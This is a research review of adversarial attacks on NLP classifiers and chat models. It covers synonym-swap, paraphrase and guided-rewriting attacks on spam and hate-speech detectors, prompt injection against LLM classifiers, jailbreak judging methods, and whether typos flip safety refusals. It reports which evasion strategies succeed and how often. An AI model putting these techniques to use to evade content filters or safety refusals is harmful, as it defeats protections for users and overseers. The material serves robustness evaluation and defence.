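Here ΔP(w) is the fall in the correct label's score when the best synonym replaces w, and S(w) is the fall when "unknown" replaces it. The softmax turns the S values into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e^S(w). These weights differ fairly little. If S is 0.33 for "superb" and 0.04 for "acting", the first weight is only e^0.29, or 1.34, times the second, so in practice the order must depend mostly on ΔP(w).

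PWWS lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. When Ren and colleagues chose synonyms the same way but replaced words in the order they appeared, accuracy fell to 10.00%, with 15.06% of the words replaced. PWWS's replacement order mostly reduced the number of words changed, and only slightly increased the number of successful attacks.

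On AG's News, PWWS reduced the accuracy of a word-based convolutional network to 56.72%, while TextFooler reduced that of a similar network to 1.5%. The most likely reason is the source of the synonyms. PWWS takes them from WordNet, a hand-made dictionary that lists few synonyms for most words, while TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours. Some of TextFooler's extra successes may therefore come from accepting looser synonyms, although PWWS isn't strict in every respect, since it also replaces names with the place or person that occurs most often under the other labels.

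All of these attacks look up candidates for a word without regard to the sentence around it, although some check the fit afterwards. The replacement can therefore make no sense in context. In an example from *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020), TextFooler changed the description of a film from "a portrait of grace" to "a spitting of grace", presumably by way of "spitting image".

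*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose replacement words. Before anyone trains BERT to classify reviews, it learns to predict missing words from their context, and the attack uses this original version. It leaves the original word in place and takes the words that BERT rates most probable at that position, so that the original word influences the predictions. If "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. One run of the model supplies candidates for the entire text. BERT's predictions do not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews the program has to remove the antonyms with a dictionary.

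BERT-Attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries. TextFooler cut it to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries. The genetic attack, which Li and colleagues ran on only 50 of these reviews, cut it to 45.7% with 6,493 queries. It also took about 43 minutes per review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 16 seconds for BERT-Attack. A larger version of BERT was hardly safer, as its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 12.4%.

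BERT-Attack did less well when it had little context to use. When it attacked the short second sentences in SNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to 7.4%, compared with 4.0% under TextFooler. On MultiNLI, Li and colleagues also reversed the ranking so that the program started with the least important words. Accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, but the program had to change 15.0% of the words instead of 8.8%. It seems that in texts this short, an attacker who can try enough replacements can succeed by changing almost any word.

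Li and colleagues' figures for BERT are a sounder basis for comparing these attacks than Maheshwary and colleagues' table for an LSTM on IMDB, because all three attacks in Li and colleagues' test were run on the same kind of classifier. Maheshwary and colleagues list accuracies of 3.0% after the genetic attack, 2.0% after PWWS and 0.3% after TextFooler, but the first two figures match the results in the original papers, whose classifiers differed. The genetic attack was also run on reviews cut to 100 words.

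### One word is often enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful attacks changed just one word. Against BERT on film review sentences, this was true of 49.2% of TextFooler's adversarial examples and about two-thirds of those from two attacks that get their candidate words from language models. On AG's News, the shares ranged from 17.0% to 38.6%. The same words also recurred. For example, putting "online" into business stories repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology stories.

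Xu and colleagues measure how easily a classifier's label can be changed by replacing a single word. The flip capability κ(w) of a word w is the share of correctly classified sentences whose label can be changed by replacing any one word with w. A classifier's robustness ρ is 1 minus the average of κ over its whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three words whose values of κ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, ρ would be 0.7. The real vocabulary has about 30,000 words, and trying each of them in every position of every sentence would take far too long, so they use the gradient to estimate which replacements are likely to change the label and test those first.

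They report that 95% of words can flip at least 6.5% of sentences, but κ counts a flip even when the new word changes the sentence's meaning. If "terrible" replaces "superb" in the film review and the classifier's label changes to "negative", the flip counts towards κ("terrible") even though the new label is correct.

The attack they built on this measure does limit how much the meaning can change. It takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries each one in every position, which makes 1,000 versions of a twenty-word sentence. Among the versions that flip the label, it selects one that is fluent and close to the original. It succeeded against BERT 82.7% of the time on AG's News and 93.5% on film review sentences. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients only to compute κ beforehand, so an insider could leak the word list to people with no access to the classifier.

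In the same tests, TextFooler succeeded on 65.2% of AG's News items and 72.4% of film review sentences. Jin and colleagues' figures work out to about 87% for both. In the study of Charmer, the character attack from the previous section, TextFooler reached 95.2% on film review sentences. The classifiers and test details varied, so each success rate applies to a particular setup rather than to TextFooler in general.

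### Rewriting the whole sentence

Unlike a word-substitution attack, a paraphrase attack can change the order of the words as well as the words themselves. For example, it could turn the film review into "Although the plot is thin, the acting is superb and the ending works." Most of the evidence, including "superb", is still there, but the classifier may have seen few reviews with that structure.

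Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a model to write such paraphrases on request, using over 50 million pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair came from a collection of texts in English and Czech, and the other was a machine translation of the Czech version into English. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, analysed both. The model received one sentence and the structure of the other, and learned to write the other. A user supplies only a sentence and a rough template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a subject and a verb, and a second model fills in the rest of the structure.

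With one template, "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". People rated 100 of the paraphrases and judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not paraphrases. Translation into Czech and back did about equally well, at 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. But it mostly swapped words and often left the sentence structure unchanged.

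Iyyer and colleagues then wrote ten paraphrases of each test sentence and counted the sentence as broken if the classifier, an LSTM, got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. The controlled paraphrases broke many more sentences than back-translation did, both for sentiment and for entailment. The program didn't use the classifier's scores to guide the rewriting, so it resembled the blind attacker of the first section, except that it had ten attempts. If about 18% of the paraphrases fail to keep the meaning, a set of ten will contain nearly two such failures on average, and the classifier may be right to change its answer on those. But this problem affects back-translation about equally, so it can't easily explain the difference.

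Paraphrases can also reveal errors that a model makes across many texts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, looked for rewordings that kept the meaning but changed a model's answer, and generalised them into simple replacement rules. A rule might replace "film" with "movie" (an invented example). Once someone has found a rule that works, they can apply it to a new text without searching or querying the model. In tests on models for three kinds of task, the rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts had found. Ribeiro and colleagues meant the rules for debugging, and retraining the models on reworded examples removed many of the errors without reducing accuracy.

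### Language models as classifiers

Instead of training a classifier for each task, many developers now ask a large language model a question, such as whether a message is spam, and take the label from its reply. The older attacks might be less effective here, because the model's vast training data probably includes "splendid" in many kinds of sentences.

Despite its title, *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) tested BERT and four models of the same generation, all already trained to label film reviews. BERT-Attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with two or three changed words and about 85 to 135 queries. A more cautious attack, which drew replacements from a prepared list, needed only about two queries but succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small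 sample. The study adds little to what was known in 2020, beyond a reminder that the successful attacks need many queries and that a service could watch for long runs of nearly identical texts.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, did test two 2024 chat models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The models had to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news from an instruction alone. The researchers compared two kinds of attack. In the first, a language model followed fixed instructions to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text. In the second, a language model rewrote the text freely, using the classifier's earlier answers to guide its next attempt. Both attacks started only from harmful texts that the classifier had recognised. The table shows the share that escaped detection after each attack. For the guided attack, it covers the more elaborate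 of two versions.

| Task | GPT-4o, fixed edits | GPT-4o, guided rewriting | Llama 3 70B, fixed edits | Llama 3 70B, guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 1.00% | 51.51% | 0.00% | 63.54% |
| Spam, second collection | 0.00% | 47.36% | 0.00% | 61.28% |
| Hate speech | 0.00% | 96.81% | 1.14% | 98.88% |
| Toxic comments | 0.00% | 75.00% | 0.00% | 86.00% |
| Fake news | 1.15% | 65.48% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

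The rates for fixed edits are so low that each of the three nonzero rates probably reflects a single text. Sultana and colleagues conclude that small changes no longer mislead modern language models easily. That is probably right for changes that aren't chosen for their effect on the model, but such changes did little harm to the old classifiers either. TextFooler and similar attacks succeeded because they tried dozens or hundreds of versions and used the classifier's scores to guide their edits. When Charmer searched in that way against the much smaller Llama 2-Chat, it flipped most labels with about two character edits. In the 2025 comparison, the guided attack both received feedback and had more freedom to rewrite, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

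The high rates for guided rewriting also need some caution. A language model judged whether each new text was close enough to the original, and a hateful comment that has lost its hateful part is no longer an adversarial example. Sultana and colleagues noticed a similar problem with the simpler version of the attack. Many of its successes against Llama on spam were short fragments of the original message, but the Llama model judging similarity had accepted them.

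A chat model used as a classifier also has a weakness that BERT lacks. It takes its task from written instructions, so it can mistake part of the text it is classifying for a new instruction. Attacks that exploit this, known as prompt injection, succeeded 38% to 100% of the time against Llama 3 70B, depending on the task, but at most 5.81% of the time against GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's training, which taught GPT-4o to prioritize a developer's instructions over anything in the user's text.

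The guided attack received only labels, which would have seriously hindered the older word-substitution attacks. But a language model can make an informed guess about which parts of the text led to its detection and change them. The attack worked even when the attacker used a different model from the one under attack. When GPT-4o wrote the texts and Llama 3 70B classified them, between 47.81% and 93.10% escaped detection.

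## Did the altered texts still mean the same?

Suppose an attack flips a classifier's label on 90 of 100 positive reviews, but 40 of those 90 no longer praise the film after being altered. The classifier made a mistake on 50 reviews and was right to change its label on the other 40. The success rates published for TextFooler and similar attacks would include all 90, because a program, not a reader, checked whether each new text was close enough to the original.

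*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) prints ten randomly chosen TextFooler attempts against BERT. One review calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", which changed BERT's classification from negative (83.9%) to positive (99.8%). The swap passed both of TextFooler's similarity checks. "Hardly" and "just" are nearly interchangeable in "the film had hardly begun", which may be why their word vectors are close, and the two versions of the review share seven of their eight words. But "hardly memorable" is a complaint, while "just memorable" is, if anything, faint praise. In another example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, but many people would also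 read the altered version as negative.

### What readers made of TextFooler's texts

Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 film review sentences altered to fool an LSTM and 100 entailment examples altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers completed each rating task. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time for reviews and 85% for entailment. On a scale from 1 to 5, their grammar ratings fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 for reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for entailment. They also rated whether each pair's meaning was similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for entailment. Jin and colleagues also list some failures, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money.

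Taken at face value, these figures would rule out only about a tenth of TextFooler's successes. Even that may be too many, since people also disagree about unaltered texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) therefore compares people's accuracy on altered texts with their accuracy on the originals, and treats a gap as the sign of invalid examples. The earlier studies of HotFlip and of one- and two-letter misspellings made the same comparison for character edits and found gaps of about two percentage points.

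Morris and colleagues thought that the question about meaning had been too easy, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ. Morris and colleagues instead showed crowd workers both versions with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They collected ten answers for each of 100 successful attacks per dataset. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues 2.70, both well short of 4 ("agree"). For film review sentences alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, which converts to 0.59 on the scale on which Jin and colleagues had found 0.91. The two studies used different altered sentences, but the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap.

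An example can still be valid even with a low rating for meaning. If "superb" becomes "pleasant", the review loses some of its meaning but remains positive, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong. The 92% agreement on labels is therefore more relevant to validity than the 3.37 rating for meaning.

### Stricter rules, fewer successes

Morris and colleagues divide the constraints on an altered text into four kinds, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The text must keep its meaning, which rules out changing "summer's" to "winter's". It must also stay grammatical, which rules out changing "compare" to "compares". The overlap constraint limits how many characters may change. Finally, a reader should not suspect tampering, as they might on seeing "Am I gonna compare thee".

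TextFooler often broke these rules. In half of its examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People asked to tell real film review sentences from computer-altered ones were right 69.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but they mistook 43% of the altered sentences for real. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who swapped words by hand also added grammatical errors, to 34.7% of texts compared with 56.5% for TextFooler.

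Morris and colleagues then rebuilt the attack with the same search and stricter rules. They asked people which word pairs could replace each other without changing a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum similarity between word vectors at 0.9. (For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report a minimum of 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report 0.5.) They also tested five similarity thresholds for whole sentences and chose 0.98, at which people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They rejected any swap that introduced an error the grammar checker found. The table shows the results against BERT. Nobody rated meaning for the two entailment datasets.

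| Texts | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment, SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Entailment, MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

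Thresholds this high reject good swaps along with bad ones, so the fall from 86.6% to 10.6% doesn't measure the share of invalid examples. In the random sample of ten, TextFooler succeeded nine times under its own rules and once under the stricter ones. One of the lost examples changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept. The stricter figures show that BERT copes fairly well with very cautious synonym swaps.

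The experiment also shows that TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack because it accepted looser synonyms, not because its search was better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film review sentences and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the stricter rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The advantage of TextFooler's search was speed, since the genetic search needed more than forty times as many queries.

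### Five readers for each text

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people check labels on a larger scale. To build a reliable set of adversarial examples for several tasks, including sentiment and entailment, they used existing attacks to generate candidates against three models (BERT, a successor called RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models). A program kept a candidate only if all three models misclassified it. It also rejected word-level changes that affected more than 15% of the words, and kept the sentence-level rewrites closest to the originals. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four chose the original label.

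If we count only the texts that survived, no attack succeeded more than 11% of the time on any task. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on film review sentences and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MultiNLI. Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled people as well.

Their own breakdown does not support that. The program had removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, and an example that fools only BERT may be valid. Of the texts that people read, 30% to 40% failed because the readers disagreed too much and 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label, so roughly a third to a half passed. The check would also have rejected about 15% of unaltered MultiNLI examples, since the workers' combined vote matched the official label on only 85% of a sample of them.

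Typos did better than most synonym swaps. Wang and colleagues used TextBugger without its synonym option, and on three of the five tasks it had the highest success rate after filtering. Readers also agreed more about its texts than about almost any others.

The early success rates were inflated, but the examples that passed still caused many errors. ELECTRA, which was not used to generate the examples, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tests and 41.7 on the adversarial set, which also includes examples written by people and texts with distracting additions.

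Later researchers have not always adopted these checks when describing attacks. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, a study of how to detect altered texts, Tuck and Verma (2026) still say that such attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time while preserving meaning. For their detector, they kept only those altered texts that had fooled the classifier.

### What a spammer needs

A spammer doesn't need to care whether a crowd worker would find the message suspicious or ungrammatical, as long as a few recipients respond. Morris and colleagues accept that the right constraints depend on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as they can read it. Requiring every attack to be fluent can therefore understate the threat.

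Testing under strict rules understates the threat by an amount that depends on which rule the attacker can ignore. Morris and colleagues removed their stricter rules one at a time. Without the grammar checker, success on film review sentences rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Without the sentence-similarity rule it rose to 28.7%, and without the word-similarity rule to 52.9%. So a spammer gains much more from choosing words freely than from ignoring grammar. The message must still make its offer to be of any use to the spammer, but that limit is much looser than a similarity of 0.9. A spammer can also use misspellings, which people read easily but the grammar checker would reject.

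### From the altered request to the reply

For a chat model, an altered request is valid if the reply usefully answers the original one, so we check the reply rather than the altered text. If an edit changes the request's meaning, the model may answer the new request well, but a judge comparing the answer with the original request should still give it a low score.

Before 2024, many studies checked only whether the model had refused, often by searching the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Souly and colleagues tested how misleading this was on 1,361 replies from models of that period, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Because few attacks worked on these models, they added Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety tuning. Five people rated how fully each reply served the harmful request, and the reply's score was their median rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Searching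 for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the more successful attacks lower on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one. The StrongREJECT judge, which scores how specific and convincing a reply is, overstated success by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

The requests had to be chosen as carefully as the judge. Some earlier collections included questions that models answered without any attack, or that nobody could answer. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests that major models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that a judge could tell a good answer from a bad one.

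In two tests of 37 attacks, successful attacks tended to make answers worse. Both tests were designed to keep refusals out of the result. One used Dolphin, which hardly ever refuses, and the other put harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. The loss of quality did not protect models from an attacker who could try many attacks. The best single attack averaged 0.74 out of 1 on GPT-4o, but choosing the best of the 37 for each request raised the average to 0.95. Some of that gain may come from the judge's mistakes, because picking the highest of many scores favors those that are too high by mistake.

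Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge still matters. They tried eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). They judged the replies by searching for refusal phrases, by using a classifier trained on human preferences, and by asking another language model to apply the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks and for the unaltered requests. The number of attempts differed between attacks, so the table doesn't compare them fairly.

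| Change to the request | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive framing | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two methods and the least successful under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated translation as the task. These replies contain no refusal, but they give the attacker no new information.

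The disagreement over fictional scenarios is harder to resolve. The trained classifier found no successes, while the StrongREJECT instructions gave a success rate of 37.3%, so neither method is consistently stricter than the other. Nguyen and colleagues did not have people label the replies independently. The accuracy Souly and colleagues measured for their judge may not apply when a different model follows the same instructions. The judging model also wrote the persuasive requests, which could have favoured the attack that ranked highest. The 31 returned translations are therefore firmer evidence than any ranking in the table.

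## Do ordinary typos change whether a chat model refuses?

*Latent Undertow* by David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of the messages people send to language models contain typos or grammatical errors. Most people send a message only once, so the relevant measure for ordinary typos is how often the typos in a single request change the model's decision to refuse or answer.

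A model might miss the harm in a misspelt request because it doesn't understand the request. It might also understand the request but still make a different decision about whether to refuse than it would if the spelling were correct. Misspelt harmless questions with known answers help to tell these cases apart, because a model that answers them correctly has probably understood them.

### How well chat models read noisy text

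*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares random typos with typos chosen by a white-box search. The search uses gradients to find the most influential words in a question, tries typos in them, and keeps the version that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The table gives average accuracy on maths problems, reasoning puzzles and exam questions, with four typos in each question. Vicuna-33B received the typos that the search found using Mistral-7B.

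| Model | No typos | Random typos | Searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Random typos lowered these models' scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and typos found by search lowered them by 8.3 to 11.9. (The paper gives Gemma-7B's drop as 6.3 points, but the difference between its scores is 8.3.) On a sample of 100 questions from each collection, the 2023 version of GPT-4 lost only 3 points with four typos that had misled Mistral-7B, and 5 points with eight.

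The older classifiers also stayed fairly accurate despite random misspellings, so they differ more clearly from chat models in how much a typo chosen by a search program harms them. A single edit chosen this way roughly halved BERT's accuracy on film review sentences, whereas the best single typo that Gan and colleagues' program found lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on maths problems from 43.7% to 38.6%. Some of that gap must come from differences between the searches. The search against BERT was exhaustive, while Gan and colleagues' program tried only a sample of typos and was guided by the probability of one apologetic sentence.

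*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses typos that are more like the ones people make. Its program mimics hitting neighbouring keys, alters long words and the later letters of a word more often, and swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences altered this way to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program didn't account for the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages and put no typos in numbers or the task instructions.

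When Zhao and colleagues tested chat models with one typo for every ten words, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. Size made less difference in the Qwen3 family, where the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%. In English, Gemma's score rose from 56.4 to 57.5, while OLMo's fell from 57.5 to 55.8 and Qwen's fell from 62.3 to 58.8. Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently the most robust language, but Qwen lost a smaller share of its score in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English.

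When typos were frequent, realistic ones reduced accuracy much less than unrealistic ones. With seven typos for every ten words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of maths problems when the typos followed the keyboard layout, but only 12.0% when they didn't. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the model's training data contained realistic typos.

In translation, misspellings lowered the score of the same small Gemma model much less than that of a 2017 system, though the comparison is rough. Real misspellings in nearly half of the words lowered the score of one of Belinkov and Bisk's German systems by about two-thirds. When Zhao and colleagues gave the Gemma model errors from Wikipedia's edit history, its score fell by a fifth, from 35.2 with one error per ten words to 28.1 with four. The languages and texts differ, and the Gemma figures start from text that already contained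 some errors.

Some current models can read text that is much worse than this. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues wanted to stop people from pasting exam questions into chat models, so they inserted an invisible character after every character of a question (*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, 2025). DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of the maths problems, down from 94.4%, and it solved 70.6% with three invisible characters after each visible one. Boucher and colleagues had reported in 2021 that three such insertions in an entire text could make most models useless. Other chat models did worse than DeepSeek-Reasoner. Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one insertion per character and to 2.2% with three, and the Llama models solved almost none of the problems.

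Zhuo and colleagues also fed models the clean problems one character per token. Qwen3-32B's score dropped only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but Qwen3-0.6B's dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%. Larger models have evidently learned to assemble words from pieces that rarely appear on their own. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, traced how this develops in OLMo-2 7B, using published copies of the model from different stages of training. They split programming prompts into unusual tokens and measured how far the model's internal vectors moved from their usual values. The shift shrank during training but never disappeared, and it grew in the last layer. Prompts with typos showed much the same pattern.

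A few typos in a request should therefore rarely stop a capable chat model from understanding it, but they may still change whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but didn't reduce the drop caused by typos. Safety tuning may have the same limitation if its examples are mostly well spelt.

### What happened to the refusals

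Most of *Latent Undertow* concerns probes, which read a model's internal activations, but an appendix tests refusals. David and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and 50 harmless prompts. They sent clean, lightly noisy and heavily noisy versions of each to three small open models. Light noise meant three or four errors near the end of the message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a stray capital or a missing full stop. Heavy noise put typos in about half the words. They did not search for damaging typos or retry any request.

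Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each reply to a noisy prompt with the same model's reply to the clean prompt. It judged whether the model had interpreted both prompts as the same request, and whether the replies were equivalent in content, depth and the decision to refuse. It refused to handle one biosecurity request, which removed six pairs of replies and left 594. The model had interpreted both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of these pairs, and the replies were equivalent in 76.6%.

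The judge also recorded whether the response flipped between refusal and compliance in each of the 294 harmful pairs. It flipped in 27 pairs (9.2%), 12 toward refusal and 15 toward compliance.

It is less clear how many of the flips came from heavy noise. David and colleagues write that the flips toward compliance were concentrated there, and give rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. Each model received 49 harmful requests with heavy noise, so these rates correspond to 10, 8 and 4 flips, or 22 in total. But the study counted only 15 flips toward compliance under both kinds of noise together, and its results table has no column for flips. The three rates most likely cover flips in both directions, in which case heavy noise caused 22 of the 27 flips and light noise caused the other five. The table below follows that reading and adds 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method).

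| Harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise: same request understood | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Light noise: equivalent reply | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Heavy noise: same request understood | 98% | 92% | 86% |
| Heavy noise: equivalent reply | 63% | 76% | 63% |
| Heavy noise: flips, either direction (est.) | 10 of 49 (20%) | 4 of 49 (8%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| 95% interval for the flip rate | 11% to 34% | 3% to 19% | 9% to 29% |

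The intervals overlap so much that the test can't show which model is most stable. Qwen's true rate could be 19% and Llama's 11%. The overall rate of 9.2% has an interval of about 6% to 13%, which is too narrow because the test reuses the same 49 requests for every model and both kinds of noise.

Llama's results also suggest that noise can change whether a model refuses a request even when the model interprets it correctly. Under heavy noise, Llama still interpreted 48 of the 49 harmful requests (98%) correctly, but its decision to refuse or comply probably changed on about ten.

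### How many flips would happen without typos?

A model can change its decision even when the request stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, including two from David and colleagues' test. In one part of the study, each model answered every request five times with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same reply each time. The label still changed at least once for 5.1% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 12.0% with Qwen3 8B. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips and to inconsistent judging.

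David and colleagues also used greedy decoding, but they compared only two replies, whereas Larsen compared five. Two of Larsen's five runs picked at random would differ about half as often as the full set, on perhaps 2.5% of requests for Llama and 6% for Qwen. In David and colleagues' test, light noise flipped the decision in five of 147 pairs, or 3.4%. Larsen's rates are somewhat too high for this comparison, because they count partial compliance as a third label, so a change from partial to full compliance is also a flip. Even so, a few ordinary typos may flip few, if any, more decisions than sending the same request twice. Heavy noise flipped 22 of 147, or 15%, which does seem to be more than repetition alone would produce.

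Judge models are another source of error. In Larsen's study, two judge models disagreed on the labels for 10.9% of replies, more than the flip rate in David and colleagues' test.

The results also depend on which requests are tested. In Larsen's closer look at Llama, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89.3% falling below the study's threshold for stability, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. HarmBench contains many copyright requests, so some of the 27 flips may involve requests for song lyrics, which these models refuse inconsistently even without typos.

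### Why flips in both directions matter

The split of 15 to 12 looks more like noise acting on close decisions than typos hiding the harm in a request. If typos hid the harm, nearly all the flips should go toward compliance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives a probability of 0.52 to a first token that begins a refusal and 0.48 to one that begins an answer. With greedy decoding, it refuses every time. A typo that lowers the refusal probability by 0.05 turns the refusal into an answer, but the same shift makes no difference to a request that starts at 0.97. A request that starts at 0.48 can just as easily go from an answer to a refusal. Heavier noise causes larger shifts, so it flips more requests in both directions.

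The data are too few to prove that flips are equally likely in both directions. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time, but the data are also consistent with a true rate of up to 72% of flips being toward compliance.

The two counts are also out of different totals, and David and colleagues don't say how many of the clean requests the models refused. Larsen's models refused roughly 80% to 90% of similar requests. If the models in the typo test refused 80%, then 15 of about 235 refusals turned into compliance (6%), while 12 of about 59 other replies turned into refusals (20%). A typo would then have been more likely to make a model refuse a request it had answered than answer one it had refused. Overall, compliance rose by only three replies in 294, or one percentage point.

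*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) offers some support for the idea that rewording is most likely to change a refusal when the decision was already close, although its alterations were not necessarily typos. GPT-4o refused 1,554 of 1,625 altered requests (95.6%), which comprised 25 variants of each original. If the exceptions had occurred at random, about 67% of the originals would have had at least one. Only 27.7% did, so the exceptions were concentrated in a minority of the original requests.

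None of this gives an attacker a dependable bypass. Even if all 15 flips toward compliance occurred under heavy noise, the typos would have helped a person sending one heavily misspelt request about one time in ten. A flip also doesn't necessarily mean a useful answer, since the judge didn't rate quality. David and colleagues describe Llama's response to a misspelt question about getting into a guarded building as a failure of its safety tuning, but Llama said it could not assist, then added general remarks about barriers and access control. That reply would fall somewhere in the middle of Reuter and Schulze's continuum.

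The test also leaves out over-refusal, because the judge recorded flips only for harmful requests. The evidence on harmless requests is indirect. Gan and colleagues' search pushed models toward an apology on ordinary maths problems, but they measured wrong answers rather than how often the models declined.

### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest studies include misspellings among many other changes. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, including misspelling them, and tested more than 50 models of the time. They found that rewriting could change refusal rates considerably, and singled out rarely used languages, technical terms and uncommon dialects.

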